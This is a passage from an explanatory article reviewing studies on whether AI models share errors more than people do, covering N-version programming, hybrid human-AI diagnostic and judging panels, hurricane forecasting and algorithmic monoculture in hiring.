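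Hiring combines several of these cases. An employer can see how well its recruits do, but not how well the applicants it rejected would have done. If a screening model wrongly rejects everyone with a career gap, the employer never sees evidence of the mistake. A manager who ignores career gaps would provide that evidence by hiring some of those applicants. Hiring a few rejected applicants at random would also provide it, without any human diversity. Either way, someone would still have to judge how well the new recruits did, at least in jobs where doing well means satisfying colleagues and customers.

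## Experiments on whether AI models fail together more than people do

A manager or a second model can catch a screening model's mistakes only if they make mistakes on different applicants. Engineers faced the same problem long before language models, when they began using N-version programming for safety-critical systems. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. This works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input. In 1986 two researchers published a test of that assumption with human programmers, and forty years later another team repeated it with AI agents.

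### Twenty-seven people and one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output values differed from a trusted version's.

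The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing the two experiments, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written by students at different universities failed on some of the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, also failed on all 323. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would have been unlikely to share even one.

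Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one student forgot one of the orders the points could be in. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson doubt that the specification caused the mistakes, because they had rewritten it after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities.

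### Why people who never confer still fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that working separately does not guarantee independent failures, because some inputs are harder than others. Let h be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a given input. If two programmers work entirely separately, the chance that both fail on a random input is

(average of h)² + variance of h

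The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause trouble and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.1%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 100 in a million.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would not greatly reduce shared failures.

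Even so, voting helped. A single program failed on about 702 inputs per million on average. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that a majority vote among three programs failed on about 37, compared with about one if failures had been independent. Their later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that a NASA-led study of 20 programs also found dependent failures. In that study, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

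### The same program written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 AI models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The models worked through five coding tools, which let them write, run and correct code. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

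Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Most shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs in all three languages contained this mistake.

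Twenty-one programs failed at least once, which makes 210 possible pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which is possible only if 16 of the programs had identical failures.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting could not remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

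### Why the totals do not rank people against AI

| | People, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million for a vote of three | about 37 | 131 |

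People's programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the AI programs less than four times as often. These totals seem to favour AI, but they count an input the same whether two programs fail on it or twenty, so sixteen programs with identical failures add no more to the total than two would.

The voting results, however, suggest that the AI programs' failures overlapped more. Voting among three programs removed about 95% of the average human program's failures but only 66% of the average AI program's. The AI programs were better individually, but groups of three AI programs failed more often than groups of three human programs.

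That is still only weak evidence about people and AI in general. The AI result depends heavily on one mistake about circles, and a specification without circles might have reversed the order. The human programmers were students, and Shape of Code notes that later studies of people found much lower error rates. Many of the AI models were successive versions from the same company, which may have made them more alike than models chosen for variety. The models may also have seen the specification in training, since it has been public for decades.

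### Voting on 224 coding problems

Measuring how often models share failures across different kinds of tasks requires more than one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote solutions in five languages under three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests, simulated majority votes among the rest, and counted a problem as solved only if the vote passed every test.

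They scored voting by dividing the gain it produced by the gain that independent failures would have produced. For example, if voting raised the success rate by four percentage points and independent failures would have raised it by ten, the score would be 0.4. The scores were 0.43 for groups of three solutions and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the solutions came from one model, the scores were 0.27 and 0.24. Using several languages helped less than using several models, and varying the instructions hardly helped.

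The least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its solutions passed the basic tests, while the strongest pair reached 97%. A developer who can identify the best model in advance may therefore gain nothing from having several models vote.

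Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones allowed. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the measure of overlap tends to rise with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many extreme tests as ordinary ones. Failures could also look more varied than they were. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged.

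The scores do not show that models share more failures than people would. The calculation for independence assumes that all tests of the same kind are equally hard, and groups of human programmers would also fall short of the result it gives.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

When two models give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, their disagreement reveals a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer instead, using 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

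Random choice is a low standard, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even students who have never met tend to fall for the same ones. The comparison shows that models' errors are far from random, but not whether people's errors would be more varied.

Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer also gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

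More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for who developed each model. The estimates for the 71 models imply that two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 2025 with a measure that also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

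Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms with the same vacancy each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants randomly, only 0.3% would have gotten none. But competent human managers would not rank at random, and they would agree that some applicants were unsuitable. The simulation therefore shows that many people are still rejected by every firm when firms use different models. It does not show that human managers would leave fewer people without interviews.

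### Whether accuracy really makes models more alike

If errors overlap more as models improve, variety among models will become less useful just as people rely on them more. But mistakes in the answer key could produce part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, and every model answers those questions correctly but is marked wrong. Two models that each score 95%, and otherwise err independently, would show an error correlation of about 0.59, compared with only about 0.06 for two that each score 65%. As models make fewer real mistakes, the questions with wrong keys make up more of their apparent errors.

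Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite on coding problems. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because strong models avoid the simple faults that weaker ones share. The researchers had checked their tests against solutions written by people, so faulty answers were probably less of a problem. The difference could also come from the tasks or the choice of models. The twelve models they tested did not include the largest available.

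More recent models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for averaging, these three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small models, which were right 66% of the time on average, had an error correlation of only 0.20.

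On a second dataset, about safety, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time and the small ones 65%. The correlations were 0.60 for the leading models and 0.29 for the small ones. A few faulty labels cannot explain that gap, because both groups made many apparent errors. But the gap could arise if the leading models consistently disagreed with whoever set the labels.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On the first dataset, errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.64–0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases,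 and errors were not clearly more similar within model families than between them.

Models give similar answers even to questions with no single right answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that 16 models, given 15 short case descriptions, produced responses about as varied as those of 1.69 independent contributors. Adding more models brought in few new views, though this does not mean that the models were wrong.

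### Choosing models that differ

The obvious remedy is to choose models from different families, but lower error correlation does not always mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept

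p² + r·p(1 − p)

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers that share to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar limit in 15 openly available models. They used each model's internal activity to estimate what it treated as true. With one estimation method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding a model from another family therefore helps only if that model is accurate enough.

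Ross Tieman and Evan Markou tried a more precise way to choose. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, published in September 2026, they used file compression to estimate how differently models produce their answers. A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With C(x) and C(y) as the compressed sizes of the two answers, and C(xy) as the size of both together, the distance between them is

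(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers each compress to 100 bytes and compress together to 120, the distance between them is 0.2, and if they compress together to 195, it is 0.95. Answers can also look similar just because they have similar lengths or use the same letters equally often, so the researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling each answer's bytes and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could explain.

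The researchers applied the measure to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Pairs of models that were further apart on the measure tended to share fewer wrong answers. After adjusting for accuracy and for differences in meaning, the correlation averaged −0.216, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was negative on all ten sets, but distance explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs ranked on shared wrong answers. Using two stronger methods to measure meaning weakened the correlation to −0.128 and −0.106.

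The modest link still had some practical value. Tieman and Markou used the measure to select 200 groups of five models from the half a million possible, and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. Under majority voting, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the other groups' 12.7, and slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. The selection needed no answer key, so a developer could use it on a new task.

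Differences in meaning, even when considered alone, had almost no relationship to shared errors. Groups chosen for such differences still gave somewhat fewer wrong answers, probably because models that differ in meaning also tend to differ in how they produce answers.

Another option is to mix strong and weak models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on the first dataset. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the safety dataset, where the small models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

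Developers can therefore get somewhat more variety from existing models by choosing them carefully, without adding people. Tieman and Markou caution that there is not much variety to choose from. The 38 models they studied came from 20 providers, yet differed little in what their answers meant or how they produced those answers. Tieman and Markou suspect that developers use similar data and designs, and sometimes train models on one another's output.

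### Comparisons with people's errors

Few experiments outside programming measure how correlated errors are among AI models and among people on the same task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier work in which the correlation among human forecasters was usually 0.1–0.3, but the people and the models answered different questions.

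*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) had people and four AI models judge the same 999 images to test whether they could detect fake legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66–0.84 between pairs of models. The correlations between people and individual models were much lower, at 0.26–0.34, so people could catch some of the models' mistakes on this task. These correlations do not measure how much people's mistakes overlap with one another, which would determine how much a second or third person adds.

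In everyday reasoning, people and models can be much more alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that both often missed a one-word change that reversed the right answer to a problem about cause and effect. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and question format, Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, agreed with individual participants as closely as they agreed with one another. On such problems, a person who checks the model's answer may well make the same mistake.

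## Experiments that add people to groups of AI models

Researchers have combined the judgements of people and AI models in hybrid groups to test whether the people correct enough of the models' mistakes to make up for the right answers they turn wrong. The useful comparisons are with the best single model and with an all-model group that has as many members as the hybrid group.

### Physicians and models on the same written cases

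*Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024) used 2,133 written patient cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. About 3,700 physicians, most still in training, had supplied 40,762 diagnoses. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2.

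Physicians could name several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and each model named five. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each physician or model then gave one point to its first diagnosis, half a point to its second, a third of a point to its third and so on, multiplied by a weight for that physician or model. If a model puts a wrong diagnosis first and the right one third, and a physician names only the right one, the right diagnosis wins by 1.33 points to 1 with equal weights.

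The weights came from a separate fifth of the cases, where members gained weight for being right when others were wrong. In a group of three, a member who alone had the right answer gained two thirds of a point. If two members had it, each gained a third of a point, and if all three had it, none gained anything. All physicians shared a single average weight because many had diagnosed too few cases to be weighted individually.

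Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five together beat 85% of physicians. Adding one physician still improved each model and the group of five. The models left a correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30–38% of those cases, and five physicians together named it in 55–65%. The models agreed with one another more than they did with physicians, especially when both answers were wrong.

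This is good evidence that physicians knew things those five models did not. The study did not compare adding a physician with adding a sixth model of a different kind, so it is weaker evidence that only people could have supplied that knowledge. Adding a physician also helped the best model least. The platform's editors may have screened out very difficult or rare cases, and the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the study involved no real patients and did not look at treatment.

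### Groups of the same size

Abels and Lenaerts made the fairer comparison by testing groups of eight people, eight models or a mixture on genuine and altered headlines. The 18 models dated from 2023 to early 2025.

The researchers used a statistic called Q to measure how far two judges' mistakes overlapped. Q is calculated from two products. The first is the number of headlines both judges got right times the number both got wrong. The second is the number only the first judge got right times the number only the second got right. Q is the first product minus the second, divided by their sum. If two judges are both right on 50 headlines and both wrong on 20, and each alone is right on 15, then Q is (1,000 − 225)/(1,000 + 225), or 0.63. The ordinary error correlation for the same counts is only 0.34, so Q makes overlap look larger than the correlations in the previous section do.

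Q averaged 0.39 among people, 0.86 among models and 0.55 in mixed groups. Whether the extra variety improved accuracy depended on how the group combined its answers. The models in the table are those that scored highest on a standard test of general knowledge.

| How the group combined its answers | Eight people | Eight models | Mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 61.1% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
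| One learned weight per member | 67.1% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| Separate weights for each kind of headline | 74.9% | 75.2% | 81.3% |

The average person was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But when each person's answers were weighted separately for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity, eight people did about as well as eight of the best models. The weights let the group rely on each person for the subjects that person judged well.

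Plain averaging benefited much less from the same variety. When Abels and Lenaerts chose the models at random, the plain average of a mixed group was right 64.1% of the time, slightly less than the 65.2% for models alone. GPT-4o by itself was right 72.1% of the time, more often than any plain average.

Mixed groups also reduced a bias that the models shared. With separate weights, groups of the best models still gave genuine good news about White people a likelihood 0.11 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than good news about African Americans. The gap was 0.04 in mixed groups. This result bears more directly on the robustness claim than a gain in average accuracy, because adding more of the same models would not remove the bias. However, it comes from one set of headlines, and Abels and Lenaerts did not try to make the models themselves more varied, for example by training them differently.

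### Low overlap can come from guessing

*Can You Trust What You See?* reports low correlations between people and models, but a low correlation alone doesn't make a judge worth adding to a panel. A coin toss, for example, has no error correlation with any model. The study used 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, and 1,200 fakes. The judges were 136 people without forensic training and four models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

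All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of images, while most models were right and most people wrong on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. The researchers conclude that only a person in the process can catch what the models all miss, but they did not measure the accuracy of any combined verdict.

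Six in seven of the images were fake, and the models called most of the difficult fakes real. A coin toss would therefore have "rescued" about half of the fakes that the models missed. People did better than chance, with 64.8% of their verdicts right, but they caught only 48.5% of the fakes from the strongest image generator. They also called 35.8% of genuine photographs fake, while no model called any genuine photograph fake.

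Suppose a court receives 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are fakes from that generator. At these rates, an average model would catch three fakes and reject no genuine photographs. A typical person would catch about 24 fakes but reject about 340 genuine photographs. The person's suspicion is some evidence of a fake, because people suspect a larger share of the fakes than of the genuine photographs, but a court could not reject a photograph on that basis alone. It could respond to the suspicion by asking for the original file or a witness.

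### Pooling answers and giving advice

In these three studies, people answered without seeing the models' answers. Berger and colleagues write that in the dominant research setup, the AI instead gives advice and a person decides. Advice can make the person more accurate while reducing the whole system's ability to detect mistakes.

Suppose an AI wrongly decides 10 of 100 job applications, and a manager working alone wrongly decides 20. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2 applications and they disagree on 26, which a colleague can review. If the manager instead sees the AI's decision first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, the manager's mistakes fall from 20 to 15. But both are now wrong on 6 applications instead of 2, so a colleague who reviews their disagreements can catch only 4 of the AI's 10 mistakes, down from 8.

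A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on human and AI combinations. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations performed on average 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

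These figures are strong evidence that adding a person to a good AI does not always help. They are weaker evidence about pooling independent answers if most of the experiments used the advisory arrangement that Berger and colleagues describe. *Beyond AI advice*, a paper from March 2026, concludes that pooling independent answers improves accuracy.

Discussion can also reduce independence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about an unfamiliar scientific topic and then chose the correct statement. Majority votes of people who judged separately were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Much of that rise came from reading the debate, since single judges also improved, from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people then discussed the question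 with one another, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). When they discussed it with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, too little to rule out chance. The researchers had assigned each model a side to argue, so the experiment did not test discussion with impartial AI models.

The same experiments suggest that discussion can help a varied panel even when it includes no people. Panels of seven AI judges from several models, with different invented personal backgrounds, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they deliberated, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

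### Asking people only about uncertain cases

An employer can avoid much of the harm from a weaker judge by consulting people only where they are likely to do better than the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having an AI and people judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI, which could search the web, checked every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable checks that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. About five or six people rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6%.

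The researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the people's only where the AI was at most 62% confident. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people were right 71.3% of the time. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%.

The gain is the share of cases that people decide multiplied by their advantage on those cases, which here is 14.6% times 10.8 percentage points, or about 1.6 points. If a better AI were unsure about only 5% of sentences and people kept the same advantage, the gain would drop to about half a point. The real gain may also be slightly smaller than 1.6 points, because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. They also compared people only with the AI that was unsure, and a different AI might also have done better on those 280 sentences.

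Jain and colleagues then gave people some of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. In a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of individuals working alone from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped these more skilled people, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

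*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found much smaller gains. Across nine sets of questions, people were right far less often than the AI, by 25.4 percentage points in the main comparison. People did better than the AI on only one set, by 1.7 points. The best ways of combining them beat the AI alone by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. On questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its two most likely answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI, so passing these questions to people achieved little.

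### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

In Berger and colleagues' procedure, a second person settles any disagreement between a first person and an AI. They tested it on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical events and criminal rearrest. The procedure beat a vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the procedure on all six datasets, even on rearrest, where it was only slightly more accurate than people. Only one of the six AIs was a language model, and the rearrest predictor was a simple statistical formula. People can therefore lower the accuracy of even quite modest software when they hold two of the three votes.

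Forecasting is a stricter test when researchers collect predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a model's training data may contain the answers to questions about past events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) avoided this problem by having people and models predict how new ventures would fare. No pair of a person and a model outperformed the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its own, even when the person was the best human expert. The only pair that did better combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, and the improvement was slight.

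Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and GPT-5's in 7,383 human forecasts. In predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They tried to lower the correlation by instructing the models to reason against the obvious answer, correct likely human mistakes or use different information. In 12 attempts, it became negative only once. On the forecasting questions, the contrarian instruction cut the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50, but the error of the best guaranteed combination of human and model forecasts fell only from 0.154 to 0.153.

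The figure of 0.96 may reflect this set of questions more than people and AI in general. The average squared error was 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5. On the usual scale for yes-or-no forecasts, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so both seem to have been confidently wrong about many of the same questions, which is unusual for forecasters. Byun and Wilder also asked whether a person gains from consulting an AI, not whether an AI gains from consulting a person.

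| Study | AI models | Result of adding people, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zöller and colleagues | Five language models, 2023–24 | Better with every model, least with the best one |
| Abels and Lenaerts | Eighteen language models, 2023–25 | 6.1 points better than eight models, with separate weights |
| Berger and colleagues | Mostly older, specialised software | Worse on all six datasets |
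| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking AI, 2025 | 1.6 points better, or 3.6 with quotations |
| *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* | Leading models of 2025 | No gain |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Study published in 2026 | 0.2–0.3 points better |

Among the language models, the newer comparisons show smaller gains. The tasks and the people also differ from row to row, so the table cannot show that better models caused the decline. The study by Zöller and colleagues provides a better comparison because it used the same cases and physicians for each model, and the best model still gained least. Together with the meta-analysis, it suggests that the gap in accuracy matters more than a model's age. The models that judged legal photographs were among the newest in any of these studies, but they were bad at the task, which left people many errors to correct.

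A cleaner test would give successive generations of models the same cases and measure how much each gains from adding the same people's answers. It would also measure the gain from adding a differently built model instead of a person. Until someone runs this test, the safest reading is that people add little to average accuracy where AI is far ahead of them, but can add a good deal where the two are close.

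### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many computer models and then issue an official forecast. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms best in 2025. The official forecast came second, and a corrected consensus, which blends the best physics-based models and adjusts for their biases, came third. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in September 2026 that the AI model was still ahead of the official track forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days.

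The National Weather Service, the center's parent agency, nevertheless calls the official forecast more skilful and consistent over many storms than any single model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 track results, though it could be true over more seasons or for tracks and wind strength together. People have kept up with the AI model better on wind strength. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September the model was only level with the official forecast on that measure.

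Hurricane forecasting resembles the advisory experiments more than the pooling ones, because the experts can see the AI's prediction before they issue their own. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its model helped the center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica in 2025. The track results therefore suggest that experts who can see an excellent model's forecast can still make it worse on average. They do not show what would happen if the center combined the AI's track with one forecasters had drawn without seeing it.

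A consensus aid, which combines several models, produced the best strength forecasts in 2026, ahead of both the AI model and the experts. The variety that helped there was among models.

### Accuracy on ordinary cases

Nearly all of these experiments measure average accuracy on cases that resemble one another, so they are weak evidence about robustness. A person who adds nothing under normal conditions might still catch a failure that every model shares.

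The photographs of legal evidence come closest to a test of changed conditions, because some image generators were much harder to detect than others. On average, the four models caught 97.6% of the fakes from the easiest generator but 5.9% of those from the hardest, where no model caught more than 14%. People's detection rate fell less, from 93.0% to 48.5%, though they also raised the many false alarms described above. Hurricane Melissa is evidence against such a human advantage, even though one might expect experience to beat a model in an extreme event like a storm that strengthens unusually fast.

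Methods that work best on ordinary cases can also give people too little influence when conditions change. Suppose an employer gives an AI's score a weight of 0.9 and a manager's a weight of 0.1, because those weights were the most accurate in normal years. A recession then leaves many good applicants with career gaps, and the AI marks each one down by 20 points. Even if the manager judges them perfectly, their combined scores are 18 points too low.

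Routing only the AI's doubtful cases to people has a similar weakness, because they never see the cases on which the AI is confidently wrong. When GPT-5.1 judged the legal photographs, it was right on 65% of those where it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29% of those where it rated it 7. Such routing would have withheld the photographs on which GPT-5.1 most needed correcting.

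## Hiring records where many employers use one vendor's algorithms

Employers compete for candidates, because a candidate who takes a job at one firm is no longer available to the others. The judges in the experiments described so far did not compete this way, since one judge's answer never limited which answers the others could give. Theorists have worked out what happens when competing firms share an algorithm, and researchers can now check part of that theory against a large set of records from one vendor.

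### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies firms that take turns, in random order, to hire the best remaining candidate on their list. Each firm can use its own manager's ranking or a vendor's. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every client receives the same one, while managers at different firms make independent errors.

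Suppose two firms each have one vacancy, and three candidates would be worth 10, 3 and 1 to whichever firm hired them. For simplicity, assume every ranking is either correct or exactly reversed. A manager ranks them correctly 70% of the time, and the algorithm 80% of the time.

| Rankings used | Average value of each firm's hire | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use managers | 5.68 | 11.35 |
| One uses the algorithm, one a manager | 6.30 with the algorithm, 5.40 with the manager | 11.70 |
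| Both firms use the algorithm | 5.60 | 11.20 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Their hires are then slightly worse than if both had kept their managers. The shared ranking is reversed 20% of the time, and both firms then pass over the best candidate. Two managers both pass over that candidate only 9% of the time. Managers hire the weakest candidate more often, but usually in place of the middle one, which lowers the overall quality of hires only a little. Overall quality is highest when just one firm keeps its manager, but that firm does worse than its rival and has no reason to volunteer.

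Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however good the managers are, there is always some more accurate algorithm that produces this effect. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on each list is on average better than the second name. It also requires that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The loss does not depend on a sudden change in circumstances, so there may be no visible failure to draw attention to it.

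The calculated losses are small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the hires was about 4% lower than with managers. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the pattern of errors. Sharing a ranking makes no difference under one standard model, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

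The case for managers weakens as the algorithm improves. In the example above, two firms that share an algorithm do better than two managers once the algorithm is right more than about 82% of the time. But variety can still help beyond that point, even without human managers. Two separate algorithms that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, would beat one equally accurate shared algorithm by 12.55 to 12.10.

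*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which AI does all the screening. Half of all job seekers are highly productive, and two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the job seekers. CVs and cover letters are equally informative. If one firm's AI reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same source.

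Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best that any combination of sources could achieve. In the actual market, earlier firms have already hired some of the candidates whom a firm would have hired under the best combination. If those candidates account for at least half of the best total, the actual total must be at least half of it, because somebody hired them. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of the best total were still available when the firms that would have hired them made their choices. Each of those firms could have obtained its share of that value by switching to the source it uses in the best combination. If no firm wants to switch, the firms' actual hires must be worth at least as much.

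A guarantee of half still allows a large loss. The guarantee also assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A model that consistently ranks good applicants with career gaps below weaker applicants would violate this assumption. If rankings can violate it without limit, the loss can also grow without limit.

### Who gets hired in a larger market

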